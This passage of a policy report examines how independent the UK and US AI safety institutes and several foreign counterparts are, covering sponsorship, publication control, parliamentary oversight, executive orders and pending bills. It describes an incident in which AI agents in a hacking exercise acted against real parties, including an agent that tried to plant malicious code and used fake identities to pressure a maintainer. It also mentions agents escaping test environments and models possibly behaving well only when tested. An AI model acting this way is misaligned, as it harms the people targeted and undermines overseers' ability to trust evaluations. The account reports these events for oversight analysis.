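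Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the science ministry. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which brought it closer to ministers. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that members of the Lords used an urgent question to press the new government on what the abolition meant for AI and science funding. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed it as part of the abolished ministry.

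There is a case for the move, since sponsorship of ARIA went to the business department and a testing body is probably better off elsewhere. But the separation is incomplete. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee addressed its September letter on AI safety to Narayan as a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Narayan is therefore accountable for testing AI developers while also working in a ministry that wants them to invest.

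Jade Leung's career shows the same mixture. Until the end of September 2026 she was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports that when she stepped back for personal reasons, Narayan praised her both for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government makes it easier to build data centres. She is now vice-chair of the institute, security adviser to the prime minister's AI taskforce and a part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

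An adviser who sees the prime minister regularly can warn him directly, while a more distant body would have to put the warning in a report that might go unread. But she may also have to tell him that a policy she helped design has made things worse. The American Atomic Energy Commission had the same problem as an organisation.

### Reporting its own accident

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff had given AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with open internet access and the developers' protective filters switched off.

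According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The comparison is fairly fair, because Mythos 5 did 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did 35. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, then created fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

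The institute also set out its own mistakes:

- It had long judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.
- Nobody was monitoring the exercise live, and the behaviour went on from 25 July until the alert three days later.
- In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits.

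The institute promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and extra checks on its tasks. It also began discussing an outside review with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

AISI published all this on 4 August (MLex, *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*, 2026), a week after the discovery. Ministers followed with a written statement to Parliament on 7 September.

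The report's speed and detail count in the institute's favour, particularly because the report embarrassed two companies whose models the institute needs. But the institute could hardly have stayed silent. The code had been on a public website, at least one outsider had already challenged it, and OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents of their own. In the report, the institute also presents the accident partly as a success, because it revealed the kind of behaviour the institute exists to uncover.

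The review also deserves some caution, because AISI is choosing its own examiner, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. But METR has its own reputation to protect, and AISI would find it awkward to drop a reviewer it has already named.

The test of the institute's independence from industry came four weeks later, when Anthropic released its next Mythos model.

### Autumn 2026

The institute's access to unreleased models had never been secure. According to Computer Weekly, a Commons committee was worried in 2024 by reports that developers had not let the institute test some models before release, despite their agreement at Bletchley Park. By June 2026 access looked much better. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations that had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

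The next four months went as follows:

- On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check users' nationality and had to disable both models, as Senator Gillibrand's office's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) recounts. Access returned on 1 July.
- On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners. AISI had not tested it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.
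- By 9 September the story was in the press. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.
- On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
- On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had examined them.
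- On 12 October Narayan said that the institute would keep its early access. Its scientists were already evaluating the latest models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), after work with the developers and the US government.

Anthropic may have decided on its own to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the institute. It declined to submit the model but gave similar American organisations access, according to a Financial Times account summarised in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Four weeks earlier the institute had published the worst behaviour of Mythos 5, and a company might not want the same testers to examine its successor. OpenAI's results in that report were much better, and it did submit GPT-6 Astra. A decision by Anthropic to withhold the model would also fit the prediction that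 developers hold back the models that most need testing.

There is no direct evidence of retaliation, however. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave no reason for its decision and did not connect it to the July findings. The company had already admitted that its own agents had escaped from test environments, so the British report was not its first bad news that summer.

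American pressure is the other possible explanation. The request reported in September came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a senior official defended the request because these were American companies, and said it had been policy "with every new frontier model". If that is literally true, the policy covered Mythos 5.1 too. Anthropic had a particular reason to comply. The American government had forced it to disable two models in June over foreign access, and presumably regards nearly all of the institute's staff as foreigners.

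The later events fit this explanation better. The request went to two rival companies at once, and both companies' models became available again after Britain had negotiated with Washington. A company punishing the institute for a bad report would have acted alone, and would have had no reason to relent after talks between governments.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra at about the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, which is hard to square with American pressure as the explanation. The White House wanted to go first and did not ask for a permanent ban, so its agencies may have finished with Astra early enough to leave time for a British test, though this is a guess. American pressure probably explains late September, but the reason for the Mythos 5.1 decision remains uncertain. American pressure and Anthropic's own caution could both have played a part, since Anthropic had lost two products in June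 and might have held the model back without being asked.

If Washington was the cause, a foreign government can cut the institute off from the firms it examines, a kind of dependence that the older bodies mostly lack. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that British officials feared Washington alone would review frontier AI.

The remedy came from the institute's sponsor. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for the change. An institute at arm's length from ministers would have been freer to criticise them but might have struggled to reach anyone in the White House. Narayan was confident about the latest models but told Bloomberg that anyone reliant on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

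The institute did not become visibly timid afterwards. By late October it was publicly disagreeing with Anthropic about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have detected that they were being tested. The difference matters to customers because a model that behaves well only during tests is not safe. The dispute was mild, but an institute anxious about its access could easily have avoided it.

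### Answering to Parliament

Parliament is the nearest thing the institute has to an outside guardian. In July 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business, asked the institute for a meeting. On 7 September he complained to its director, Henry de Zoete, that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The date the institute finally offered fell in the recess for party conferences, when members would be away. Byrne wrote that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament, and he sent a copy of the letter to Narayan.

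The institute had some excuse for the delay, since it changed ministries and dealt with a serious accident during those weeks, and it is unclear how much of the delay was its own doing. Under the British government's rules for select committees, civil servants give evidence on behalf of ministers and under their directions. If MPs ask an official of the institute whether a minister has interfered, the official is supposed to answer as that minister's representative. Because of these rules, a select committee would be poorly placed to protect the institute's independence even if it received faster replies.

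The institute did appear before Byrne's committee on 13 October. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee first heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left, then questioned four developers about matters including their work with the institute. The last panel included the institute and senior officials.

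Its November report, *Guardrails for growth*, praised the institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that ministers had defended the voluntary system in August without ruling out a law. In a September letter to Byrne, Narayan (2026) was still keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

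### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, sent the prime minister a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was accelerating development. They said they were highly uncertain, but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times quoted this last passage in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

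Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a committee of senior MPs the next day. He also called the institute "a global asset" and credited Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who founded it, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He then set out four principles for AI: human control, transparency, independent verification and use for good.

The directors deserve credit for putting an uncomfortable judgement in writing and stating how unsure they were. Their letter was a little awkward for the government, which was relying on the same companies' voluntary cooperation and had no bill to offer. But it was also very useful to Burnham, who had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date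 on the letter. His own announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), appeared on the government website ten minutes before the letter did. It is hard to believe that the warning surprised him.

One clear benefit of publishing the full text is that anyone can now compare the letter with what the prime minister said about it. The Straits Times, which carried a Reuters report, attributed to the institute the view that AI able to improve itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript those are Burnham's own words, which he added after reading out a passage that called the prospect highly uncertain.

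None of this tests what happens when a finding displeases the government. The institute has served three prime ministers from two parties, and no minister is publicly known to have blocked one of its findings. A harder test would be a damning report on a company whose investment ministers were seeking, or a letter telling the prime minister that his own policy was failing. The public could read AISI's letter that Monday because Burnham, who received it, chose to release it. The government website lists him and the Prime Minister's Office as its publishers.

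## The American institute's record, 2023 to 2026

The American institute looks much like Andy Burnham's on paper. But Burnham chose to publish his institute's warning, while American officials have mostly used the same power over publication to keep theirs quiet.

| Feature | CAISI's position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | None of its own; the Commerce Department set it up inside NIST, the standards agency |
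| Appointment and removal | In the administration's hands, with no protection from dismissal |
| Money | About $10 million a year from Congress, plus a loan |
| Staff | A small expert team inside NIST |
| Access to information | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Control of publication | The administration can stop reports without giving a public reason |
| Outside guardian | None, though members of Congress ask questions |

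Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The centre received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer also reports a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising government technology. The loan brings the total for 2026 to about $15 million.

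The loan explains why budget comparisons with Britain differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the British institute's budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer, which counts the loan, puts it at almost six times. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the centre could use more money. People who can test AI models earn far more in the private sector, and he wanted to attract them for "tours of duty". These short stays bring in expertise, but many testers will soon need another job. Testers whose reports stay secret can't impress future employers with their toughness the way the SEC's lawyers could.

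### A change of purpose

Late in its first full year, 2024, the institute and its British counterpart tested two American models before release, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month.

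In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute and gave it the task of defending American firms against foreign regulation. Mitchell reports his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". A year later the same administration was using national security to justify tighter control of the renamed institute's work.

The change was milder than many people had feared. The centre stayed inside NIST and went on testing models. In a statement that MacKenzie published at the time, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described it as the same core mission under a new name. CIO Dive quoted the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, welcoming the continued emphasis on voluntary testing.

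The published work did change, however. Every full model evaluation listed on NIST's website for the next year concerned a Chinese developer. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, for example, found that the model was the most capable yet from China but still behind the leading American ones. These reports included American models mainly for comparison. The centre had therefore stopped publishing full evaluations of American models well before anyone reportedly ordered it to stop publishing.

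### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, and replaced him within days. Mitchell's sources said that the department changed its mind before it had finished hiring him. But Transformer reports that the White House stepped in four days after he started, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

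It was reasonable to object that Burns would be examining a company he had just left, much as Matt Clifford would have chaired ARIA while working for Anthropic. But the department did not give that reason. It thanked him and said it had decided to move in a different direction. If Transformer is right, the objection was that his old employer had fallen out with the sponsor, which is a worrying reason to remove the head of a testing body. It suggests to staff that a connection with a company the sponsor dislikes can end their careers there.

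His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months. Neither he nor the department gave a public reason, so it would be wrong to treat his departure as a protest. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was to run the centre in the meantime (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks (Morris, *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*), but ABC News reported in November that the centre still had none.

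An acting head who already runs a large agency has less time to defend a small unit within it, but Raman has standing in government that a newly hired outsider would lack.

### The order of 2 June

Between the two directors' departures, the administration changed who tests AI models and who hears about the results. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the testing agreements the centre had signed that month with xAI, Google and Microsoft. The deletion didn't necessarily end the agreements.

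On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order deals mainly with models that could help people break into computers, and it works roughly like this:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability.
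2. They set a threshold on those tests. The NSA's director decides which models pass it and so become "covered frontier models".
3. Developers who take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

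The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret ones, so it knows a great deal about hacking, but it has much less experience of publishing findings. Under the order, the same official helps set the standard and then applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake.

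As a remedy, the Federation proposes bringing in research centres that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres don't depend on developers for money, so they would be fairly independent of industry. They would be less independent of the Defense Department, which would select them and already pays for much of their work.

The order left CAISI with a smaller role. NIST says CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, so other agencies now handle the most sensitive tests of hacking ability. Morris adds that the White House did not list the centre among the participants in "Gold Eagle", a new clearinghouse that coordinates work on security flaws and manages access to some advanced models.

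A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports. According to Gizmodo's summary, the pause was to last while the government put the order into effect.

### A decision made elsewhere

Three days after that report, the Commerce Department issued the order that took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline until 1 July. This should have been an ideal occasion for CAISI, since the department also contains NIST and the order concerned the dangers of particular models, which the centre exists to assess.

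Transformer's account suggests that the centre's work hardly mattered. The centre seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do. But the decision resulted from a struggle among people with access to the president, including David Sacks, his former AI adviser, Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Fall was not among the seven officials Politico had named as weighing in when the White House first responded to Mythos. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

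The centre also had only a marginal role when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Semafor, which called the reviews under the new order "nominally voluntary", reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict the model to users the government approved.

This evidence has gaps and comes largely from unnamed officials with their own sides to defend. Transformer's main funder also pays for work on AI safety. Test results can also influence officials who never cite them. If the centre had told Fall's superiors that Mythos 5 was unusually good at hacking, that might have alarmed the people who then argued about what to do.

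OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer because it has much less money, or it may have reported them only in private. Either way, outsiders have very little evidence for judging whether the American testers do their job well.

### The argument for secrecy

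The administration has a serious case for controlling this work from the centre of government. The order cites "national security considerations that require coordinated action across executive departments and agencies", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a summary by supporters, lists protecting American technology from foreign adversaries among the order's aims. If a public report shows that an American model can attack a certain kind of network, hostile governments learn which model to steal.

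Coordination is also a problem. If the NSA concludes that a model is dangerous while CAISI publishes a reassuring report based on unclassified tests, companies and allied governments won't know which to believe.

These are good reasons to keep certain results secret, but weaker reasons to stop publishing altogether, since an institute could still publish a model's overall rating. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI developed 600 chemistry questions with the centre, kept them away from the models, and still published general results for about 30 models. Most models answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

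The government has withheld its framework for voluntary testing as well as test results. It finished the framework in August 2026 but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what the government promised developers in return for access. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the legal group Protect Democracy sued under the freedom of information law and obtained 132 pages of records. He judged that they revealed the framework "very partly". In 1973 the same law helped to bring out the Atomic Energy Commission's estimate of reactor deaths, so a court may eventually do more for openness here than any official.

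### A senator's request and what followed

In his letter of 30 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd accepted much of the administration's reasoning. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked only that the centre's research be published "to the extent possible". According to the text his office released, he argued mainly from competition with China. The centre had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and he wanted such warnings to continue.

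He got roughly that. The centre finished its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and published it on 17 July. On 23 July it published a study of Moonshot's Kimi K3, done with the British institute, and later one of GLM-5.3. No similar report on an American model has appeared on NIST's list since the halt.

The centre continued to publish research on methods and on foreign rivals, but not reports on the American companies' own models. The Associated Press overstated the change in November when it reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The centre also published guidance in the autumn on how companies should prepare for accidents during training and testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) then invited comments on a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps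 someone do a task they could not otherwise do.

It is impossible to say whether Budd's letter made a difference. Reports on Chinese models suit the administration anyway, and officials may never have meant the pause to cover them.

The reports themselves seem honest. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the Chinese model about as capable overall as an American one released only six months earlier, a result unflattering to the US government. The centre also wrote that GLM-5.2 might resist some attacks better than other Chinese models. Readers therefore have some reason to trust the staff on the subjects they are allowed to write about.

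The Kimi study also weakens the security argument for silence about American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The centre had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. So the government was willing to publish how well American models hack when the result made a Chinese competitor look weak.

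A defender could reply that a warning was the only protection left in Moonshot's case, because the company was about to let anyone download Kimi K3 and nobody could recall it afterwards. An American developer that controls its model can fix a fault quietly once the testers report it. This difference is a good reason for some delay, but not for permanent silence.

### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report in The Information. The officials would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

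The same report revealed that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. Budd addressed his letter to these two men. The public could not have known in the spring that the centre's chain of command was changing. An official announcement would have made it much easier to ask who was responsible for the halt.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement is harder to challenge than a formal transfer, because there may be no document for a court or committee to examine. Critics in the same story feared officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money, much as Jade Leung's role in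 Downing Street may have helped the British institute.

Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates the government's work on AI, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026). The intelligence agencies therefore gained influence over both AI testing and AI policy.

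The centre's second change of name meant less than its first. The whole government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, and the centre's name changed to match.

### Why the centre is still there

Despite all this, the centre remains part of NIST and has kept much of its expertise. In July its staff included Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on making models do what people intend. Two people familiar with the centre's work told Transformer that it was still testing the leading models. Its research agreement with Scale, from February 2025, outlasted three changes of director and two changes of name. The centre could still lose its leaders under the plan to move senior officials, and the Associated Press noted other departures.

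NIST's reputation is one plausible reason the institute survived. The agency has set measurement standards since 1901, and companies that disagree about much else rely on them. Budd called NIST's experts a trusted resource for American developers. This fits Carpenter's view that an established body with many kinds of supporters is hard to destroy. CAISI, which had not had time to build a reputation of its own, could draw on NIST's. But NIST's standing did not keep the reports public, and the agency faced proposed budget cuts and lost important staff in 2025.

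Industry support probably also helped. ABC News reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and backing. That is encouraging if developers value expert testing, but less so if they like the centre because it can't compel them to do anything and no longer publishes evaluations of their models. The partnership with Scale raises a similar question about independence, since Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in June 2025. Scale's chemistry results may be fair, but a government that wants independent tests should be careful about who helps to write them.

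The centre's weakness may also have protected it. It costs little, has no power to stop a release, and supplies useful evidence about Chinese competitors. Officials who disliked its other findings could ignore them or stop their publication, so they had no need to close it. This explanation fits the pattern of what continued and what stopped better than the others do. The centre also has support from both parties in Congress, and a House committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish it in law.

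### One institute, one administration

If the reporting is accurate, the centre's history shows that a government can replace the head of an AI safety institute within days, halt its reports on the leading companies and change whom its staff answer to, all without a vote in the legislature. This is one case, so it can't show how often governments will do these things.

Nearly all the interventions came from a single administration, which also fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics and dismissed the National Science Board. The cause may therefore be a president unusually ready to use his powers, and the centre's design may only have made interference easier. The British institute has almost the same weaknesses but no known case of a blocked finding. This suggests that weak formal independence allows interference but does not make it inevitable, though the British institute has not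 yet faced as hard a test.

It is also impossible to tell which feature would have helped most, because CAISI lacked a statute, a protected director, fixed publication dates and an outside guardian all at once. The Gujarat audit reforms pose the same problem, since the auditors got them all together. A director with a fixed term might have kept publishing, or might have had no reports to release.

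The timing gives mixed support to the principal-agent prediction that interference follows a change of government. The institute's change of purpose in June 2025 fits the prediction, but the harshest steps came more than a year into Trump's term, soon after Anthropic announced a model with unusual hacking skills. Rising stakes may have mattered more than the change of party. The budget stayed the same, and the pressure came through appointments and control of publication.

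If a later administration kept the same design but let the centre publish full reports on American models, that would be a much better test, because it would separate the effect of the design from that of the people in charge.

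## Applying the seven features to AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States put their institutes directly inside government, while other governments put theirs in a regulator, a state laboratory or a university. The table below scores seven institutes from 0 to 2 on each of the seven features, much as Cukierman and colleagues scored central bank charters. The scores are based on founding documents and laws, so they describe formal independence only. A feature that the documents don't cover gets 0.

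- **Legal basis:** 0 for an executive decision alone, 1 if a law permits the institute, 2 if a law requires its work.
- **Appointment and removal:** 0 if the sponsor picks and can replace the head, 1 if a host organisation does, 2 for a fixed term with removal only for cause.
- **Money:** 0 for amounts settled year by year, 1 for a sum promised over several years, 2 for a source the sponsor can't cut.
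- **Staff:** 0 if they work for the sponsor, 1 if at least some work for an outside host, 2 if the institute hires its own people and limits their ties to developers.
- **Access to information:** 0 if it depends on developers' consent, 1 if developers must report something to the government, 2 if the law allows tests without consent.
- **Control of publication:** 0 if the sponsor can stop any report, 1 if law or academic custom protects some of them, 2 if every report has a due date the sponsor can't move.
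- **Outside guardian:** 0 for none, 1 if an outside body can review some decisions, 2 if it can defend the institute against the sponsor.

| Feature | Britain (AISI) | United States (CAISI) | EU AI Office | Japan | South Korea | Singapore | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Appointment and removal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Money | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
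| Staff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Access to information | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Control of publication | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Outside guardian | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thirty of the 49 marks are zero, and both of the 2s belong to the European office. The table has no totals because a sponsor who wants to interfere will target the weakest feature, and secure funding doesn't make up for a minister's veto over reports. Some marks are close calls. For instance, Congress sets the American centre's budget, which gives the centre some protection from a president, but Congress does so one year at a time.

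The scores measure how much would stop a government that chose to behave badly, but they predict very little about how a government will behave. The British and American scores differ by a single point, yet British ministers have let their institute publish while American officials have silenced much of theirs.

### A regulator's office and institutes with hosts

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which set it up in early 2024. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. None of the other six institutes has similar powers.

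But the powers belong to the Commission, whose leaders can decline to use them. The Commission also negotiates trade with Washington and wants more AI companies in Europe, and the office's tasks include encouraging the use of AI. Combining promotion with regulation caused trouble at the American Atomic Energy Commission. The office does have distance from national governments, because commissioners may not take instructions from them. The EU's Court of Justice can annul the Commission's decisions, but this protects companies from the office more than it protects the office from the Commission.

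Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency whose head the economy minister appoints. South Korea's opened that November at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory that also develops AI. A Korean law in force since January 2026 allows the science minister to run such an institute and requires developers of the largest models to report to the minister on how they manage risks. The law doesn't require the institute to exist, so the minister could still close it.

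In May 2024 Singapore's government named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. Public agencies had founded the centre two years earlier with S$50 million. In November 2024 Canada promised C$50 million over five years for an institute whose work is divided among three bodies. An office in the industry ministry coordinates the work, the National Research Council works on the government's priorities, and CIFAR, a research charity, supports academics who choose their own questions.

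Hosting an institute at a university puts an employer between the minister and the scientists. A professor can usually publish a paper without asking anyone in government, and a university has its own reasons to resist an order to withdraw one. But a university is in a poor position to ask an American developer for an unreleased model, and few campuses can hold classified material. Such an institute may therefore be free to write what it likes about publicly available models but unable to test the ones that matter most.

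### What the American bills would change

Three texts before Congress in 2026 would give CAISI a legal basis. In the House, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) covers little besides the centre. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would also place duties on developers. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, one from each party, wrote the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*.

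| Feature | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | Future of AI Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute for five years, inside NIST | Statute for three years, under the commerce secretary | Statute with no end date, inside NIST |
| Appointment and removal | Commerce secretary appoints; no fixed term or protection | The same | NIST's director is in charge; no separate head |
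| Money | Up to $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Up to $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | None in the section that creates the centre |
| Staff | Up to 15 experts, paid as much as the vice president | The same pay limit, no cap on numbers | A separate section widens powers to hire experts |
| Access to information | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary for the centre's own tests; compulsory outside audits and incident reports | Voluntary |
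| Control of publication | The director may publish evaluations | Summaries of audit findings | NIST's director may release combined, anonymous information |
| Outside guardian | None; yearly report to two committees | None; yearly report to two committees | None; yearly report to two committees |

The sums in the House texts are ceilings, and Congress would have to approve the money separately. Even so, $20 million is twice the centre's current appropriation, and $100 million is somewhat more than the British institute's budget in 2025. All three texts would also stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the centre by memo, at least until the law expires.

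Appointment and publication would change much less. The AI Security and Innovation Act has a clause headed "Optional publication" that lets the director decide whether to release each evaluation. Under that rule, the White House could not have simply ordered the June 2026 halt. It would have had to persuade the director, but the commerce secretary could have replaced a director who refused.

The texts are also unclear about who owns a test result. Under both House versions, the centre may not publish information that a developer has "shared with or provided to" it without the developer's consent. The centre produces the results itself, but by testing a model that the developer supplied, so a company could argue that the ban covers an embarrassing result. The Senate bill lets the company decide which of its material counts as confidential. One extra sentence giving the centre the right to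 publish its own findings would settle the matter.

The AI Security and Innovation Act contains two useful duties. The centre would have to evaluate leading American systems as well as those of foreign adversaries, although it could keep the results private. The White House would have to include the centre's director in any process on AI policy, and the director could write directly to the National Security Council. Under the Act, Chris Fall, who directed CAISI in June 2026 and played little part in the argument over Anthropic's models, would have had a legal claim to be included.

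The commerce secretary could also choose to study moving the centre out of NIST, but only to another part of the Commerce Department.

A statute can also make a weakness harder to fix. Both House texts make American leadership in AI one of the centre's purposes, and the Senate bill gives it the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. A later director who wanted to concentrate on testing would have to ask Congress to change the law. The time limits in the House texts create a different risk, because the centre's supporters would have to persuade Congress to renew the law after three or five years, as the FDA's supporters do with its fee law.

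The Great American AI Act draft would let the centre charge large developers and licensed auditors enough to cover its costs, and spend the money without a further vote in Congress. The centre would set the fees by formal rule, so a company couldn't withhold payment over a bad report. It would be better protected from a hostile Congress than the FDA is, but the commerce secretary would still choose the person who sets and spends the fees.

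Three later proposals go further: Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

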